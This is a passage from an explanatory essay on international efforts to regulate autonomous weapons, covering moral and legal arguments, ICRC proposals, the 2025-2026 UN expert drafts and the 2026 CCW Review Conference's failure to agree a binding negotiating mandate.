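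Another argument against autonomous weapons is moral. In August 2026 the heads of the UN and the ICRC jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" (Al-Monitor, 2026). *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published by the ICRC on its Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, urges states to revisit a specific ban because machines should not decide who lives or dies. If software learned to recognise surrender perfectly, the argument from error rates would weaken, but this moral objection would remain. It will not persuade people who think only results matter.

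Wood's command centre is a good test of the ban because his quadcopter would kill about four of the eight civilians there, while the bomb would kill all eight. Under the ban, an army that could use only these two weapons would have to drop the bomb or call off the attack. If it dropped the bomb, about four more civilians would die because of the ban. The ban would allow a person to fly the quadcopter and approve each shot, but this would be impossible if the enemy had jammed the link. The ban would also rule out a fixed sentry gun that demands surrender and waits, which is perhaps the easiest anti-personnel weapon to justify.

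### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of new rules argue that the legality of an autonomous weapon depends on how someone uses it. Wood applies this argument to distinction. Michael Schmitt, who co-wrote the formula for uncertain targets, argued in 2013 that some conceivable autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves, but others only when someone used them unlawfully. The United States has long opposed a new treaty on similar grounds. In a UN transcript from September 2026, Russia's delegate says that existing law fully applies, that there is no convincing case for further limits and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

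The two sides agree on more than this suggests. The ICRC writes that a rigorous legal review under existing law should already lead states to adopt many of its limits. American policy contains some of them. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must stop or ask an operator. The directive leaves it to the commander to decide how long the time and how large the area should be.

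The disagreement is partly about who should set the limits. A commander judging each case on its circumstances could use an autonomous weapon against a supply van in an empty desert, which the ICRC's rules would forbid. But the commander would need error rates that few armies can measure, and states disagree about what existing law requires. A fixed limit is cruder but easier to follow. It is far easier for an officer to check that a weapon will shut down after an hour than to check that it wrongly attacks fewer than one civilian in 1,000.

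If displaced people walk into an area that the commander believed was empty, his responsibility under existing law depends on whether he should have foreseen it. If he could not have, he may have done nothing wrong, and their safety depends on the software. A rule against using the weapon near civilians also fails to protect them when nobody notices they are there. Limiting the weapon to one hour of operation at least makes it less likely that civilians will arrive while it is active.

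Existing law requires little of an operator who can no longer do anything because jamming has cut the link, but the commander must take foreseeable jamming into account beforehand. A fixed rule that the weapon must hold fire when it has no link would protect civilians more reliably, but armies that expect jamming would probably reject it.

The ICRC's proposed limits differ most from existing law when a tank stops in a village street. The tank is military by nature and the weapon does not target people, so neither of those limits prevents the attack. Existing law may also permit it, subject to precautions and proportionality. The ICRC's rule against using autonomous weapons where civilians are present would forbid the attack even if the expected harm was small, which goes beyond the proportionality rule. The drawback is that an enemy could protect tanks from these weapons by parking them in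 villages, though not from piloted drones or artillery.

### The 2026 expert text

The UN expert group, the GGE on LAWS, included most of these limits in its December 2025 draft. It said states should ensure that users can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by restricting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. States should also confine the weapon to "a defined perimeter" and restrict it to "military objects". The draft gave no figures for these limits. Weapons had to allow timely deactivation "and/or" have a mechanism to destroy or disable themselves, so an unsupervised timer could have met this requirement.

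The July 2026 draft no longer contained the restriction on targets, which the ICRC had understood as limiting them to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC asked states to restore the restriction and to add the ban on targeting people, but it still considered the draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

The group adopted a weaker version by consensus in September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The final text dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to the design and development of weapons. A month earlier, the ICRC had called the predictability and reliability requirements essential. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post report,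 adds that the two countries also forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI.

The adopted text affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and the group's chair said it also specifies how people should exercise them. Human Rights Watch does not list the limits on duration and area among the deletions.

*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) cites the Post's observation that some of the deleted safeguards resemble provisions in the Pentagon's current directive, including checks that rely on human judgement. The Pentagon had still not published its rewritten version by late September.

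### The Review Conference

The next decision fell to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the Convention's parties, a majority. But the parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

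*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and an hour and a half later both terms had been removed. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

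Work on the instrument will continue until 2028, and the experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to seek one elsewhere.

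States have already negotiated bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the Convention, where no single country could block them. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people might likewise not bind the countries most able to build them. Even states that join may later leave. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were withdrawing from the mine ban.
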